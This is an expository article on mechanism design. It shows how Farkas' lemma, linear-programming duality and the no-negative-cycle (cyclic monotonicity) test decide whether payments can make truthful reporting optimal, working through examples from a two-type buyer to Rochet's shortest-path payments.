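# Feasible payments in truthful mechanisms: linear-programming duality and Farkas' lemma

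## The constraints on payments and Farkas' lemma

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for collective decisions when the relevant facts are private and the people who hold them may have reason to misreport them. A seller wants a painting to go to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know their values. A town wants to build a bridge if the residents' total benefit exceeds the cost, but each resident would rather the others paid. The usual remedy is to charge people amounts that depend on the reports, set so that nobody gains by lying.

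Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, divide a mechanism into an allocation rule, which determines the outcome from people's reports, and a payment rule, which determines what each person pays from the same reports. If the designer has already fixed the allocation rule, perhaps because a law or a notion of fairness dictates it, the remaining question is whether any payments make honest reporting each person's best course and leave everyone willing to take part. These requirements are linear inequalities in the payments, so the question is whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. The Hungarian physicist Gyula Farkas published a general answer to that question in 1902. Vohra (2011), in *Mechanism Design*, later based an account of the field on linear programming, the theory of optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities,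 where Farkas' result is a standard starting point.

### One buyer with two possible values

A seller has one unit of a good and faces one buyer. The buyer's *type* is the private information that determines what each outcome is worth to the buyer. The buyer is either type H and values the unit at 10, or type L and values it at 4. The buyer reports a type, possibly falsely, and the allocation rule f gives the unit with probability 1 to a buyer who reports H and with probability 1/2 to a buyer who reports L.

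Averaging over the coin toss, the two outcomes have these values:

| | Outcome after report H | Outcome after report L |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to type H | 10 | 5 |
| Worth to type L | 4 | 2 |

The seller charges t_H after a report of H and t_L after a report of L. Either number may be negative, in which case the seller pays the buyer a subsidy. The buyer's utility is *quasi-linear*, which means the value of the outcome minus the payment. This is a real assumption: a unit of money counts the same for both types however much they have already paid, and the buyer cares only about averages. (A charge for half a chance may look odd, but the seller can collect an average of 2 from type L by charging 4 when the toss delivers the unit and nothing when it does not.)

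Four inequalities then describe everything the seller wants from t_H and t_L.

| Row | Requirement | Comparison of utilities | Inequality in the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H does not gain by reporting L | 10 − t_H ≥ 5 − t_L | t_H − t_L ≤ 5 |
| 2 | L does not gain by reporting H | 2 − t_L ≥ 4 − t_H | t_L − t_H ≤ −2 |
| 3 | H does not lose by taking part | 10 − t_H ≥ 0 | t_H ≤ 10 |
| 4 | L does not lose by taking part | 2 − t_L ≥ 0 | t_L ≤ 2 |

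The allocation rule determines the right-hand sides of the constraints, while the left-hand sides are the same for any two-type buyer and any allocation rule. By Farkas' lemma, the coefficients on the payments therefore determine a fixed set of tests, and feasible payments exist exactly when the right-hand sides pass all of them.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the outcome and the payments depend on everyone's reports. For an agent i, r denotes the list of the other agents' reports. If agent i reports θ, the outcome is f(θ, r) and agent i pays t_i(θ, r). An outcome x is worth v_i(x, θ) to agent i of type θ.

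Truthful reporting is a *dominant strategy* when it is best for an agent whatever the others report. A mechanism in which this holds for everybody satisfies dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC). In symbols, for each agent i, each list r and each pair of types θ and θ′ that agent i might have,

v_i(f(θ, r), θ) − t_i(θ, r) ≥ v_i(f(θ′, r), θ) − t_i(θ′, r).

The inequality does not include the other agents' true types. Agent i's value for an outcome depends only on i's own type, so the other agents affect i only through their reports r. An agent who checks the inequality for every possible r does not need to guess who is lying. Rows 1 and 2 cover the case of a single agent, where there is no r.

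Individual rationality (IR) is the formal name for voluntary participation. An agent who stays out gets zero, and taking part must be at least as good. In the *ex post* version this holds for every profile of reports:

v_i(f(θ, r), θ) − t_i(θ, r) ≥ 0 for every θ and every r.

The *interim* version is weaker. *Rigidity in Mechanism Design and its Applications* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2022) defines interim IR for an auction as follows. A bidder who knows only their own value and the distribution from which all values are drawn must have a non-negative expected profit from bidding truthfully. The bidder may still lose money, depending on the other bids.

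Interim IR can hold when ex post IR fails. Suppose a second agent joins the 10-and-4 buyer and reports "up" or "down" with equal probability, regardless of the buyer's type, and that this report does not affect the allocation. Starting from t_H = 6 and t_L = 2, the mechanism charges the buyer 3 more after "up" and 3 less after "down". Type L then pays 5 or −1 and gets utility −3 or 3, which averages to zero, so interim IR holds but ex post IR fails. The buyer's incentives do not change, because the difference between t_H and t_L is still 4 after either report. More generally, a charge that depends only on what others report cannot affect an agent's choice between reports.

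The interim condition for type L, ½ t_L(up) + ½ t_L(down) ≤ 2, combines payments from two different situations in one inequality. Each DSIC or ex post IR inequality involves only one agent and one list r of the others' reports, and no payment appears in the inequalities of two agents or two different lists. These constraints therefore split into small, independent systems, one for each agent and each r. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation*, begin their treatment of the two-type case with this observation.

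With n agents and m types each, every agent faces mⁿ⁻¹ possible lists r, so there are n·mⁿ⁻¹ separate systems. Each has m unknown payments and m² inequalities, of which m(m − 1) rule out lies and m secure participation. For example, three agents with two types each need 24 payments satisfying 48 inequalities, which split into 12 systems with two payments and four inequalities each. A working payment rule exists exactly when all 12 systems have solutions, and any choice of one solution from each gives such a rule.

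The small systems can be treated separately only if no constraint links them. Interim IR links an agent's payments across different reports of the others, and requiring the agents' payments to sum to zero at every profile links the payments of different agents. Farkas' lemma still applies in those cases, but to one large system.

### The lemma

A system of payment constraints can be written as At ≤ b, where t is the vector of unknown payments, A is the matrix of coefficients with one row for each inequality, and b is the vector of right-hand sides. The inequality must hold in every row. For the 10-and-4 buyer, t = (t_H, t_L), the rows of A are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b = (5, −2, 10, 2).

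**Farkas' lemma.** The system At ≤ b has a solution t exactly when b·λ ≥ 0 for every λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ = 0.

Here λ is a list of non-negative weights, one for each row. The condition Aᵀλ = 0 means that if we multiply each row by its weight and add the rows, every payment cancels. The non-negative λ that satisfy this condition form the *multiplier cone*, called a cone because any non-negative multiple of a member is also a member. A λ in the multiplier cone with b·λ < 0 is an *infeasibility certificate*, which the lecture slides *Alternatives* (2013) call a "certificate of infeasibility".

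One half of the lemma has a short proof. Suppose t solves the system At ≤ b and λ is in the multiplier cone. The entries of λ are non-negative, so weighting the rows by them and adding gives λ·(At) ≤ λ·b. The left side equals (Aᵀλ)·t, which is zero because Aᵀλ = 0. Hence b·λ ≥ 0 whenever the system has a solution. If a designer finds a certificate, which is a λ in the cone with b·λ < 0, then no payments can satisfy all the requirements.

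The nontrivial half of Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever no payments satisfy the constraints, some weighted sum of the constraints gives a contradiction. The geometric proof considers which right-hand sides b are feasible. For a fixed A, let K be the set of all vectors At + s, where t is any vector of payments and s ≥ 0. If At ≤ b, then b = At + s, where s is the slack in each row, so b is in K. Conversely, if b = At + s with s ≥ 0, then At ≤ b. Feasible payments therefore exist exactly when b lies in the cone K.

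Suppose b is not in K. K is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, so there is a point c in K nearest to b. The vector λ = c − b is the certificate, and checking it takes three steps.

1. For any z in K and any small ε > 0, the point c + εz is also in K, so it is no nearer to b than c is. Expanding the squared distance gives 2ελ·z + ε²|z|² ≥ 0. Dividing by ε and letting it shrink leaves λ·z ≥ 0.
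2. The vectors z = Ae and z = −Ae are both in K for every coordinate direction e, so λ·Ae is both at least and at most zero. That gives Aᵀλ = 0. The unit vectors are in K as well, and they give λ ≥ 0.
3. The point (1 − ε)c is in K too, and the argument of step 1 now gives λ·c ≤ 0. Together with step 1 this means λ·c = 0, so b·λ = c·λ − λ·λ = −|λ|², which is negative.

The argument requires K to be closed, which textbook sketches often pass over. Kager (2022), in *A Short Simple Proof of Closedness of Convex Cones and Farkas' Lemma*, quotes Broyden, who considered this "the most difficult part of a geometric proof", and points out that a closed convex set can generate a cone that is not closed. For example, a disc that touches the horizontal axis from below at the origin generates everything strictly below the axis, plus the origin. K is closed because finitely many vectors generate it, namely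 the columns of A, their negatives and the unit vectors. To prove that such cones are closed, Kager takes a convergent sequence of points in the cone and writes each as a multiple of a combination of the generators whose weight vector has length one, using as few non-zero weights as possible. Some subsequence of these weight vectors converges. Because each weight vector was as sparse as possible, the limiting weights cannot combine the generators to zero, so the multiples stay bounded and the limit point belongs to the cone.

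Rows 1 and 2 of the buyer's system can be drawn in the plane, with b₁ on the horizontal axis and b₂ on the vertical. The vectors At are the points (g, −g), where g = t_H − t_L is the gap between the two payments, and they form the line b₁ + b₂ = 0. Adding s ≥ 0 moves a point right or up, so K is the half-plane on and above that line. The weightings that cancel the payments form a ray from the origin through (1, 1), perpendicular to the line. A point is on or above the line exactly when its product with (1, 1) is non-negative. The buyer's b = (5, −2) is above the line, and its product with (1, 1) is 3. In general, K consists of exactly those b that have a non-negative product with every member of the multiplier cone, and the multiplier cone consists of exactly those λ that have a non-negative product with every point of K.

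The lemma can also be proved without geometry or limits. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, removes the unknowns one at a time by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Each row containing an unknown bounds it from above or from below, and a suitable value exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. For the buyer, t_H must be at least t_L + 2 (row 2) and at most both t_L + 5 (row 1) and 10 (row 3). Pairing these bounds removes t_H and leaves 2 ≤ 5 and t_L ≤ 8, alongside t_L ≤ 2 from row 4. Nothing bounds t_L from below, so the only condition left on the data is 2 ≤ 5. Every inequality produced along the way is a non-negative combination of the original rows, so if elimination ends in a false numerical inequality, the weights used to reach it are a certificate. The method uses only arithmetic and comparison, so rational data always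 yield a rational solution or a rational certificate.

### From mechanics to linear programming

According to the INFORMS biography *Gyula Farkas*, Farkas came to inequalities through a principle of mechanical equilibrium that Fourier stated in 1798. Lagrange's mechanics dealt with constraints in the form of equations. A ball resting on a table is constrained by an inequality, since it can rise but not sink, and Farkas wanted the conditions for equilibrium under such constraints. He began publishing this work in 1894, but the paper that later authors cite is Farkas (1902), *Theorie der einfachen Ungleichungen* ("Theory of Simple Inequalities").

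Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, identifies Farkas' 1902 theorem as a hybrid that combines equations and inequalities in non-negative unknowns. For the version used here, with At ≤ b and unrestricted t, Ball points to David Gale's 1960 book on linear economic models. The two versions differ only in form. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, derives three common versions from one another by rewriting the unknowns. A payment of either sign is the difference of two non-negative numbers, and adding a slack variable turns an inequality into an equation. Payments may turn out to be subsidies, so t is unrestricted in sign, and the multiplier condition is therefore the equation Aᵀλ = 0. If t had to be non-negative, the condition would be Aᵀλ ≥ 0.

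Economists and mathematicians mostly met the lemma through linear programming. In October 1947 George Dantzig described some early ideas on the subject to John von Neumann, who replied with a lecture on duality, the principle that every linear maximisation problem has a partner minimisation problem with the same optimal value. By 1951 Dantzig had published a proof linking linear programs to two-person games, and Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had proved general duality theorems. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's derivation of duality from game theory has a gap, and that the assumption that fills it is already strong enough to prove Farkas' lemma, which gives duality directly.

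Suppose the designer wants to maximize c·t subject to At ≤ b. The dual problem is to minimize b·λ subject to λ ≥ 0 and Aᵀλ = c. Any such λ gives an upper bound, since c·t = λ·(At) ≤ b·λ. By duality, when a maximum exists, some λ makes this bound exact. To prove this, let w be the maximum and add the row c·t ≥ w + ε to the system, where ε > 0. The enlarged system has no solution, so it has a certificate, and the weight on the new row cannot be zero because the old rows are consistent. After scaling that weight to 1, the remaining weights satisfy Aᵀλ = c and b·λ < w + ε.

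For example, the most the seller can charge type H is 7. Adding row 1 to row 4, which corresponds to λ = (1, 0, 0, 1), gives t_H ≤ 7, and the payments t_H = 7 and t_L = 2 attain this bound. If the designer only needs some feasible t, then c = 0 and the dual problem is to minimize b·λ over the multiplier cone. The minimum is zero if feasible payments exist. If they don't, the cone contains a certificate λ with b·λ < 0, and scaling it up makes b·λ arbitrarily negative, so there is no minimum.

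### The two-type case in full

For the 10-and-4 buyer, write the four weights as λ = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, λ₄). The condition Aᵀλ = 0 has one equation for each payment:

- for t_H, λ₁ − λ₂ + λ₃ = 0;
- for t_L, −λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₄ = 0.

Adding them gives λ₃ + λ₄ = 0. Neither weight can be negative, so both are zero, and λ₁ = λ₂. The multiplier cone is therefore the single ray λ = (ξ, ξ, 0, 0) with ξ ≥ 0. The lemma's infinitely many conditions reduce to one, ξ(5 − 2) ≥ 0, which holds, so the payments exist. Sinha and Anastasopoulos give this derivation for any two types and any allocation rule, and repeat it for each agent and each combination of the other agents' reports.

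We can find all the feasible payments directly from the constraints. Rows 1 and 2 require t_H − t_L to be between 2 and 5, and row 4 requires t_L ≤ 2. Row 3 is then redundant, because t_H ≤ t_L + 5 ≤ 7. Economically, it is redundant because type H can always claim to be L and get L's outcome, which H values more than L does, so if L is willing to take part, H is too.

The feasible set is a strip in the plane with corners at (t_H, t_L) = (4, 2) and (7, 2), running down without end in the direction of larger and larger subsidies. Some points in and around it:

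| t_H | t_L | H's utility: honest / lying | L's utility: honest / lying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 3 / 3 | 0 / −3 | works, H just indifferent |
| 4 | 2 | 6 / 3 | 0 / 0 | works, L just indifferent |
| 2 | −1 | 8 / 6 | 3 / 2 | works, with a subsidy to L |
| 9 | 2 | 1 / 3 | 0 / −5 | H reports L |
| 3 | 2 | 7 / 3 | 0 / 1 | L reports H |
| 8 | 4 | 2 / 1 | −2 / −4 | honest, but L stays out |

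Reporting H instead of L upgrades the buyer from half a chance of getting the item to certainty, and the gap is the price of that upgrade. The upgrade is worth 5 to type H and 2 to type L, so the price must be at most 5 for H to be willing to buy it and at least 2 for L to be willing to decline it.

Now swap the allocations, so that a report of L brings the unit for certain and a report of H brings it half the time. Type H gets 5 from honesty and 10 from lying, and type L gets 4 from honesty and 2 from lying. The rows become

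t_H − t_L ≤ −5, t_L − t_H ≤ 2, t_H ≤ 5, t_L ≤ 4.

The matrix A is unchanged, so the multiplier cone is too. The single test is now −5 + 2 ≥ 0, which fails, and λ = (1, 1, 0, 0) is a certificate of infeasibility with value −3. H reports truthfully only if L pays at least 5 more than H, and L reports truthfully only if L pays at most 2 more than H.

The nearest-point proof gives the same certificate. In the plane of the first two rows, b = (−5, 2) lies below the line b₁ + b₂ = 0. The point of K nearest to b is c = (−3.5, 3.5), so λ = c − b = (1.5, 1.5), which lies on the ray already found. Then λ · b = −4.5 = −|λ|², as in step 3 of the proof.

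For a general allocation rule the single test is

v(f(H), H) + v(f(L), L) ≥ v(f(L), H) + v(f(H), L).

The left side is the total value when each type gets the outcome meant for it, and the right side is the total when the two types trade outcomes. These are 12 and 9 under the original rule, and 9 and 12 under the swapped rule, where the shortfall of 3 is the value of the certificate. So payments can support an allocation rule for two types if and only if trading outcomes would not raise the total. Gui and colleagues derive the same inequality by adding the two honesty constraints. They call it the 2-cycle inequality because it is the shortest case of a test on cycles of types that applies to any number of types.

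If the buyer gets the unit with probability p after reporting H and q after reporting L, the payment difference t_H − t_L must lie between 4(p − q) and 10(p − q). Payments that satisfy these bounds exist exactly when p ≥ q. When p = q, both bounds are zero, so both types pay the same.

### Participation costs nothing when subsidies are free

In both versions of the example the participation rows received zero weight, and the same happens with any finite number of types. Suppose that, for a given report of the others, some payments keep an agent honest. Subtracting the same amount from every payment preserves the honesty constraints, which involve only differences between payments, and raises the agent's utility by that amount whatever the type. A large enough reduction therefore makes every type willing to take part.

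The multipliers tell the same story from the other side. Let **1** be the vector of payments that charges every type one unit. The honesty rows of A**1** are zero, because the two payments in each row cancel, and the participation rows are one. If Aᵀλ = 0, then λ·(A**1**) = 0, so the weights on the participation rows add up to zero. Since none is negative, all of them vanish, and no certificate can ever use a participation constraint. An allocation rule that fails with voluntary participation would also fail if the designer could compel everyone to take part. (With infinitely many types one more condition comes in: honest utilities must not run down without limit, or no single reduction will do.)

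It follows that even an unattractive outcome can be made acceptable. Suppose that, under the original allocation rule, the buyer must also carry out a duty costing 20, whichever report the buyer makes. The right-hand sides of rows 1 and 2 stay at 5 and −2, because the cost cancels when the two reports are compared. Rows 3 and 4 become t_H ≤ −10 and t_L ≤ −18, and the payments t_H = −13 and t_L = −18 satisfy all four rows. The seller pays the buyer under either report, and the buyer reports honestly and takes part.

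The argument assumes that the designer can pay unlimited subsidies. If the designer may not pay any, the system gains the row −t_L ≤ 0. Adding this to t_L ≤ −18 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −18. The resulting certificate of infeasibility uses the participation constraint as well as the limit on subsidies.

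## From Farkas' lemma to the no-negative-cycle test, 1966 to 1987

With two types, Farkas' lemma reduces the test to one number, the change in total value when the two types trade outcomes. With more types there are more possible trades, and a graph helps identify which ones matter.

Fix one agent and one list of the others' reports, so that the constraints form one small system. From here on s and t stand for types, and p(t) is the payment after a report of t. Type t does not gain by reporting s when

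p(t) − p(s) ≤ v(f(t), t) − v(f(s), t).

The right-hand side, ℓ(s, t), is the outcome value that type t loses by reporting s. Gui and colleagues treat these inequalities as a network, the *type graph*, which has a node for each type and an arc from s to t of length ℓ(s, t) for every ordered pair of types (s, t). An arc runs from the false report to the true type, and its length is negative when type t values the outcome meant for s more than its own. For the 10-and-4 buyer, the arc from L to H has length 5 and the arc from H to L has length −2, the right-hand sides of rows 1 and 2.

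### Multipliers as flows

A multiplier puts a weight λ(s, t) ≥ 0 on each arc. The payment p(t) has coefficient +1 in the row of every arc that ends at t and −1 in the row of every arc that starts there. (Participation rows drop out, because their weights are always zero.) The condition Aᵀλ = 0 therefore has one equation for each type t:

Σₛ λ(s, t) = Σₛ λ(t, s).

At each type, the total weight on incoming arcs equals the total weight on outgoing arcs.

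Every balanced flow of this kind is a sum of simple cycles, which are closed routes that visit each of their types once. To take a flow apart:

1. Pick an arc with positive weight and follow it to its end. Weight arrives there, so weight also leaves, along some arc with positive weight. Follow that one, and carry on.
2. There are finitely many types, so the walk must come back to a type it has already visited. The stretch between the two visits is a simple cycle.
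3. Let δ be the smallest weight on this cycle and subtract δ from each of its arcs. Each type on the cycle loses δ coming in and δ going out, so the flow stays balanced. No weight becomes negative, and at least one arc drops to zero.
4. Repeat until no weight remains. With m types there are m(m − 1) arcs, so this takes at most m(m − 1) rounds.

The quantity b·λ is the sum of weight times length over all arcs, so it equals the sum, over the cycles found, of δ times the length of the cycle. If no simple cycle has negative length, b·λ cannot be negative either. If some simple cycle does, a weight of 1 on each of its arcs is an infeasibility certificate. So payments that make honesty a dominant strategy exist exactly when no cycle in the type graph has negative total length. This condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. Written out for a list of types t₁, …, t_k with t_{k+1} = t₁, it is

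Σᵢ [v(f(tᵢ₊₁), tᵢ₊₁) − v(f(tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)] ≥ 0,

which means that passing the outcomes one place along the list never raises their total value.

With two types there is one simple cycle, so the multiplier cone in the two-type case was a single ray. There are five simple cycles with three types, 20 with four and 1,112,073 with ten. A shortest-path calculation tests them all at once, so they don't have to be listed.

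*Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman 2011) builds a theory of truthful mechanisms on the balance condition, which also has an economic meaning. In a large population, let λ(s, t) be the number of people of type t who falsely report s. Balance means that each report gains as many liars as it loses honest reporters. A designer who sees only the reports therefore sees the same number of each as if everyone were honest, and collects the same total in payments. If the lies raise the total value of the outcomes, the liars as a group are better off whatever the payments are, so at least one type gains by lying.

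### Three types that pass every pairwise check

Suppose an agent has type x, y or z, and the allocation rule gives these types the outcomes a, b and c respectively.

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Outcome under f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type x | 10 | 8 | 11 | a |
| Type y | 11 | 10 | 8 | b |
| Type z | 8 | 11 | 10 | c |

Any two types get a total of 20 from their own outcomes and 19 if they trade, so every pair passes the two-type test with 1 to spare. But the arcs from x to y, y to z and z to x each have length −1, and the reverse arcs each have length 2. The cycle x → y → z → x therefore has length −3. If x took c, y took a and z took b, the total value would rise from 30 to 33.

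The certificate puts a weight of 1 on each of the three negative arcs, which shows that no prices can satisfy all three constraints. Type x values c at 1 more than a, so c must cost at least 1 more than a. Type z values b at 1 more than c, so b must cost at least 1 more than c. And a must cost at least 1 more than b to stop type y from claiming to be x. The price must therefore rise by at least 1 at each step from a to c to b and back to a, so a would have to cost at least 3 more than itself.

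The pairwise checks miss this because each covers only one step of the cycle. Types x and z on their own need a price gap between 1 and 2, which is easy to arrange, and the same holds for the other two pairs. But the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero.

A certificate can also combine several cycles. For example, one certificate puts weight 3 on the arc from x to y, 2 on the arc from y to x, and 1 on each of the arcs from y to z and from z to x. The flow balances at every type, and it splits into two copies of the cycle between x and y, which has length 1, and one copy of the three-type cycle, which has length −3. Its value is 2 − 3 = −1.

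### Rockafellar's cyclic monotonicity

The condition came from pure mathematics. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. A *subgradient* at a point is the slope of a line, or in higher dimensions a plane, that touches the graph there and never rises above it. A convex function has many subgradients at a kink. Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, considered the reverse problem of whether, given a set of points xᵢ and a slope xᵢ* for each, any convex function has those slopes as subgradients at those points.

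A convex function g with these subgradients satisfies g(xⱼ) ≥ g(xᵢ) + (xⱼ − xᵢ)·xᵢ* for every i and j. Adding such inequalities round a cycle cancels the values of g and leaves a condition on the points and slopes alone, for which Rockafellar coined the name "cyclically monotone". To prove that the condition is also sufficient, he built the function. Starting from a fixed point x₀ with slope x₀*, he set

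g(x) = sup {(x − xₙ)·xₙ* + … + (x₁ − x₀)·x₀*},

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all finite chains of the given points. Each chain contributes a function whose graph is flat, and the upper envelope of flat graphs is convex.

When the points lie on a line, it is enough to check pairs. Rockafellar noted that this fails in higher dimensions and conjectured that in n dimensions cycles of n + 1 points would do, adding that he had not seriously looked into it. A rotation of the plane refutes the conjecture. Let types and outcomes both be points in the plane, let the value of an outcome be its dot product with the type, and let the allocation rule turn each type anticlockwise through 60° to get its outcome. If we write the types as complex numbers, the length of the cycle t₁ → t₂ → t₃ → t₁ works out at

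½ |t₁ + ωt₂ + ω²t₃|², where ω = e^{2πi/3},

which is never negative. All cycles of three therefore pass. Now take four types at the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the origin. Honesty gives each of them cos 60° = 0.5. Reporting the corner a quarter-turn clockwise gives cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so the cycle through the four corners has length of about −1.46. A smaller turn only delays the failure. A rule that turns each type through 1° passes every cycle of up to 180 types and fails on 181 types spaced evenly round a circle. In the plane, then, no fixed length of cycle is enough in general.

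### Afriat's test for consumer choices

A year after Rockafellar's paper, the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem about shoppers that has the same structure. The data are a finite list of purchases, each with the prices at the time and the bundle the consumer bought. Could one increasing utility function explain every purchase as the best affordable choice? Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the answer. Buying one bundle when another cost no more reveals a preference for the first, and a strict preference if the other cost less. A suitable utility function exists exactly when these revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers μₜ with

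uₛ ≤ uₜ + μₜ [pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ] for all purchases s and t,

where pₜ and xₜ are the prices and the bundle at purchase t. Here uₜ is a utility level and μₜ is the marginal utility of money, meaning what an extra unit of money is worth to the consumer at that purchase.

If μₜ is 1 for every t, the inequalities are the constraints of a type graph whose nodes are purchases, and a solution exists exactly when the graph has no negative cycle. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Donald Brown and Caterina Calsamiglia (2007) with the result for quasi-linear consumers. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes a violation as a money pump, meaning that the consumer could have bought the same bundles for less by buying them on different dates.

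Suppose someone buys 2 apples when the price is 1 and 4 apples when the price is 3. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because 4 apples would have cost 4 on the first day and the shopper spent only 2. They fail the quasi-linear version, because the two arcs have lengths 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × (−2) = −6, which makes the cycle negative. Buying 4 apples on the first day and 2 on the second would have cost 10 instead of 14. The purchases can still satisfy Afriat's inequalities, but only if money was worth at least three times as much to the shopper on the first day as on the second. Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, argues that the marginal utility of money is roughly constant over short periods, and that empirical work should therefore use the stricter quasi-linear test.

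Afriat's weaker condition is also used in mechanism design. Dziewulski and colleagues present a theorem of Rahul Deb and Debasis Mishra (2014) for a designer who can observe the value the agent actually got from the outcome and can claim a share of it. The theorem applies a test like Afriat's to a finite set of types. Type t beats type s if t values the outcome meant for s at least as much as s does, and strictly beats s if t values it more. Some contract makes truthful reporting optimal exactly when no cycle of these comparisons contains a strict one.

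This makes truthful reporting possible for the swapped version of the 10-and-4 buyer, where L gets the unit for certain and H gets it with probability one half, and where payments that depend only on the report cannot work. Type H values L's outcome more than L does, but L does not value H's outcome more than H does, so the comparisons do not form a cycle. One contract that works charges a buyer who reports H a fee of 2 and leaves them the full value. It charges a buyer who reports L no fee but takes three-quarters of the realised value. On average, type H gets 5 − 2 = 3 from honesty and 10/4 = 2.5 from lying, and type L gets 4/4 = 1 from honesty and 2 − 2 = 0 from lying. No such contract works for the x, y, z rule, because each outcome there is worth 10 to the type that receives it and 11 to one of the others, and the three strict comparisons form a cycle.

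### Rochet's theorem and shortest-path payments

Rochet (1987), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context*, proved the theorem in the form that mechanism design now uses. Until then the theory had mostly dealt with one good and one dimension of private information, and assumed that higher types are always willing to pay more than lower types for an extra unit. Rochet's theorem assumes only that preferences are quasi-linear. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, Rochet (2024) describes it as an extension of Rockafellar's result to arbitrary utility functions, and recalls that Rockafellar, then visiting Paris, encouraged him to attempt it.

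Adding the honesty constraints round a cycle proves one direction, as in the two-type case. Rochet proved the converse by constructing payments. Suppose there are finitely many types and no negative cycles. Choose any type r, and let p(t) be the smallest total length of a path from r to t. The minimum exists because a path that visits a type twice contains a cycle, and removing it does not make the path longer, so only the finitely many paths without repeated types matter. For the same reason, p(r) = 0.

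To check honesty, take any two types s and t. A shortest path from r to s, followed by the arc from s to t, is one way of getting from r to t. The shortest path to t cannot be longer than that, so

p(t) ≤ p(s) + ℓ(s, t),

which is exactly the requirement that type t should not gain by reporting s. This proves the theorem a second time without Farkas' lemma, and it produces the payments as well as showing that they exist.

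The x, y, z rule becomes feasible if type x values outcome a enough. The arcs that end at x lengthen by the same amount as the value rises, so the negative cycle disappears once x values a at 13 or more. Let the value be 14. The arc from y to x then has length 6 and the arc from z to x has length 3. Starting from x:

| Type | Direct arc from x | Path through the third type | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
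| x | – | – | 0 |
| y | −1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 |
| z | 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 |

The designer charges nothing for a, pays 1 to whoever reports y, and pays 2 to whoever reports z. Type x gets 14 by being honest, 9 by reporting y, and 13 by reporting z. Type y gets 11 whether it reports y or x, and type z gets 12 whether it reports z or y. So y and z are each indifferent between telling the truth and reporting the previous type on its shortest path.

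Rochet also points out that the types can belong to different people instead of being the possible types of one agent. If x, y and z are three people who each receive a different good, the same inequalities mean that nobody would rather have someone else's good at that person's price. The theorem then describes the allocations for which envy-free prices exist.

### Infinitely many types

Farkas' lemma applies to systems with finitely many rows. A system with infinitely many rows may have no solution even though every finite part of it has one, and then no certificate exists. Suppose the agent must carry out a duty whatever the report, at a cost of n to type n, for n = 1, 2, 3, .... The payment p is the same for everyone, and participation requires p ≤ −n for every n. Although a large enough subsidy satisfies any finite number of these constraints, no subsidy satisfies all of them.

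The honesty constraints do not have this problem, as Rochet's construction shows. There may now be infinitely many paths from r to t, so p(t) becomes the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of their lengths. The infimum is finite because adding the arc from t back to r turns any path from r to t into a finite cycle. That cycle is not negative, so every path has length at least −ℓ(t, r). The proof of honesty now uses paths from r to s whose lengths approach p(s). Adding the arc from s to t to these paths gives p(t) ≤ p(s) + ℓ(s, t) in the limit. So the no-negative-cycle test works for any set of types, and only finite cycles need checking.

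For example, let a buyer's value for the unit be any number θ between 0 and 1, and let the seller hand it over with probability θ. The arc from s to t has length t(t − s), so the direct arc from 0 to θ has length θ². A path that stops at θ/2 has length ¾θ², and one with n equal steps has length θ²(n + 1)/(2n). The infimum is θ²/2, and no path attains it. Charging θ²/2 makes truthful reporting optimal, because a buyer with value θ who reports s gets θs − s²/2 on average, which is largest at s = θ.

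### Truthful rules as slopes of a convex function

In that example the honest buyer's utility is θ² − θ²/2 = θ²/2. This is convex in θ, and its slope is θ, the probability of getting the unit. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) bases its account of truthfulness on this relation between utility and allocation.

In the 10-and-4 example, a buyer with value θ gets utility θ − p(H) from reporting H, a line with slope 1, and θ/2 − p(L) from reporting L, a line with slope ½. The buyer's best utility is the higher of the two lines at each θ, which makes a convex curve with one kink at θ = 2(p(H) − p(L)). The buyer prefers the half chance to the left of the kink and the certainty to the right, so both types report honestly exactly when the kink is between 4 and 10, inclusive. The gap between the payments must therefore be between 2 and 5, as before.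 The swapped rule would require a slope of 1 at θ = 4 and ½ at θ = 10, which is impossible because the slope of a convex curve never falls.

The same picture holds for any number of outcomes if we define a type as the list of the agent's values for them. The value of an outcome is then one entry in the list, so it is a linear function of the type even when the agent's tastes are complicated. For each report, utility is a linear function of the true type minus a constant, so the upper envelope G of these functions is convex. Frongillo and Kash prove that a mechanism is truthful exactly when there is a convex function G such that, at every type t, the outcome f(t) is a subgradient of G and the payment is p(t) = v(f(t), t) − G(t). The set of types can have gaps, because G extends to all weighted averages of types. The theorem also covers a forecaster whose private information is a probability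 distribution and whose pay depends on what happens.

For x, y and z, the subgradient inequalities give G(y) ≥ G(x) + 1, G(z) ≥ G(y) + 1 and G(x) ≥ G(z) + 1. These form the same impossible cycle as the price inequalities, with utilities in place of prices. In general, Rockafellar's supremum over chains from r to t equals v(f(t), t) − v(f(r), r) minus the length of Rochet's shortest path, so the two constructions are the same calculation, one in terms of utility and the other in terms of payments.

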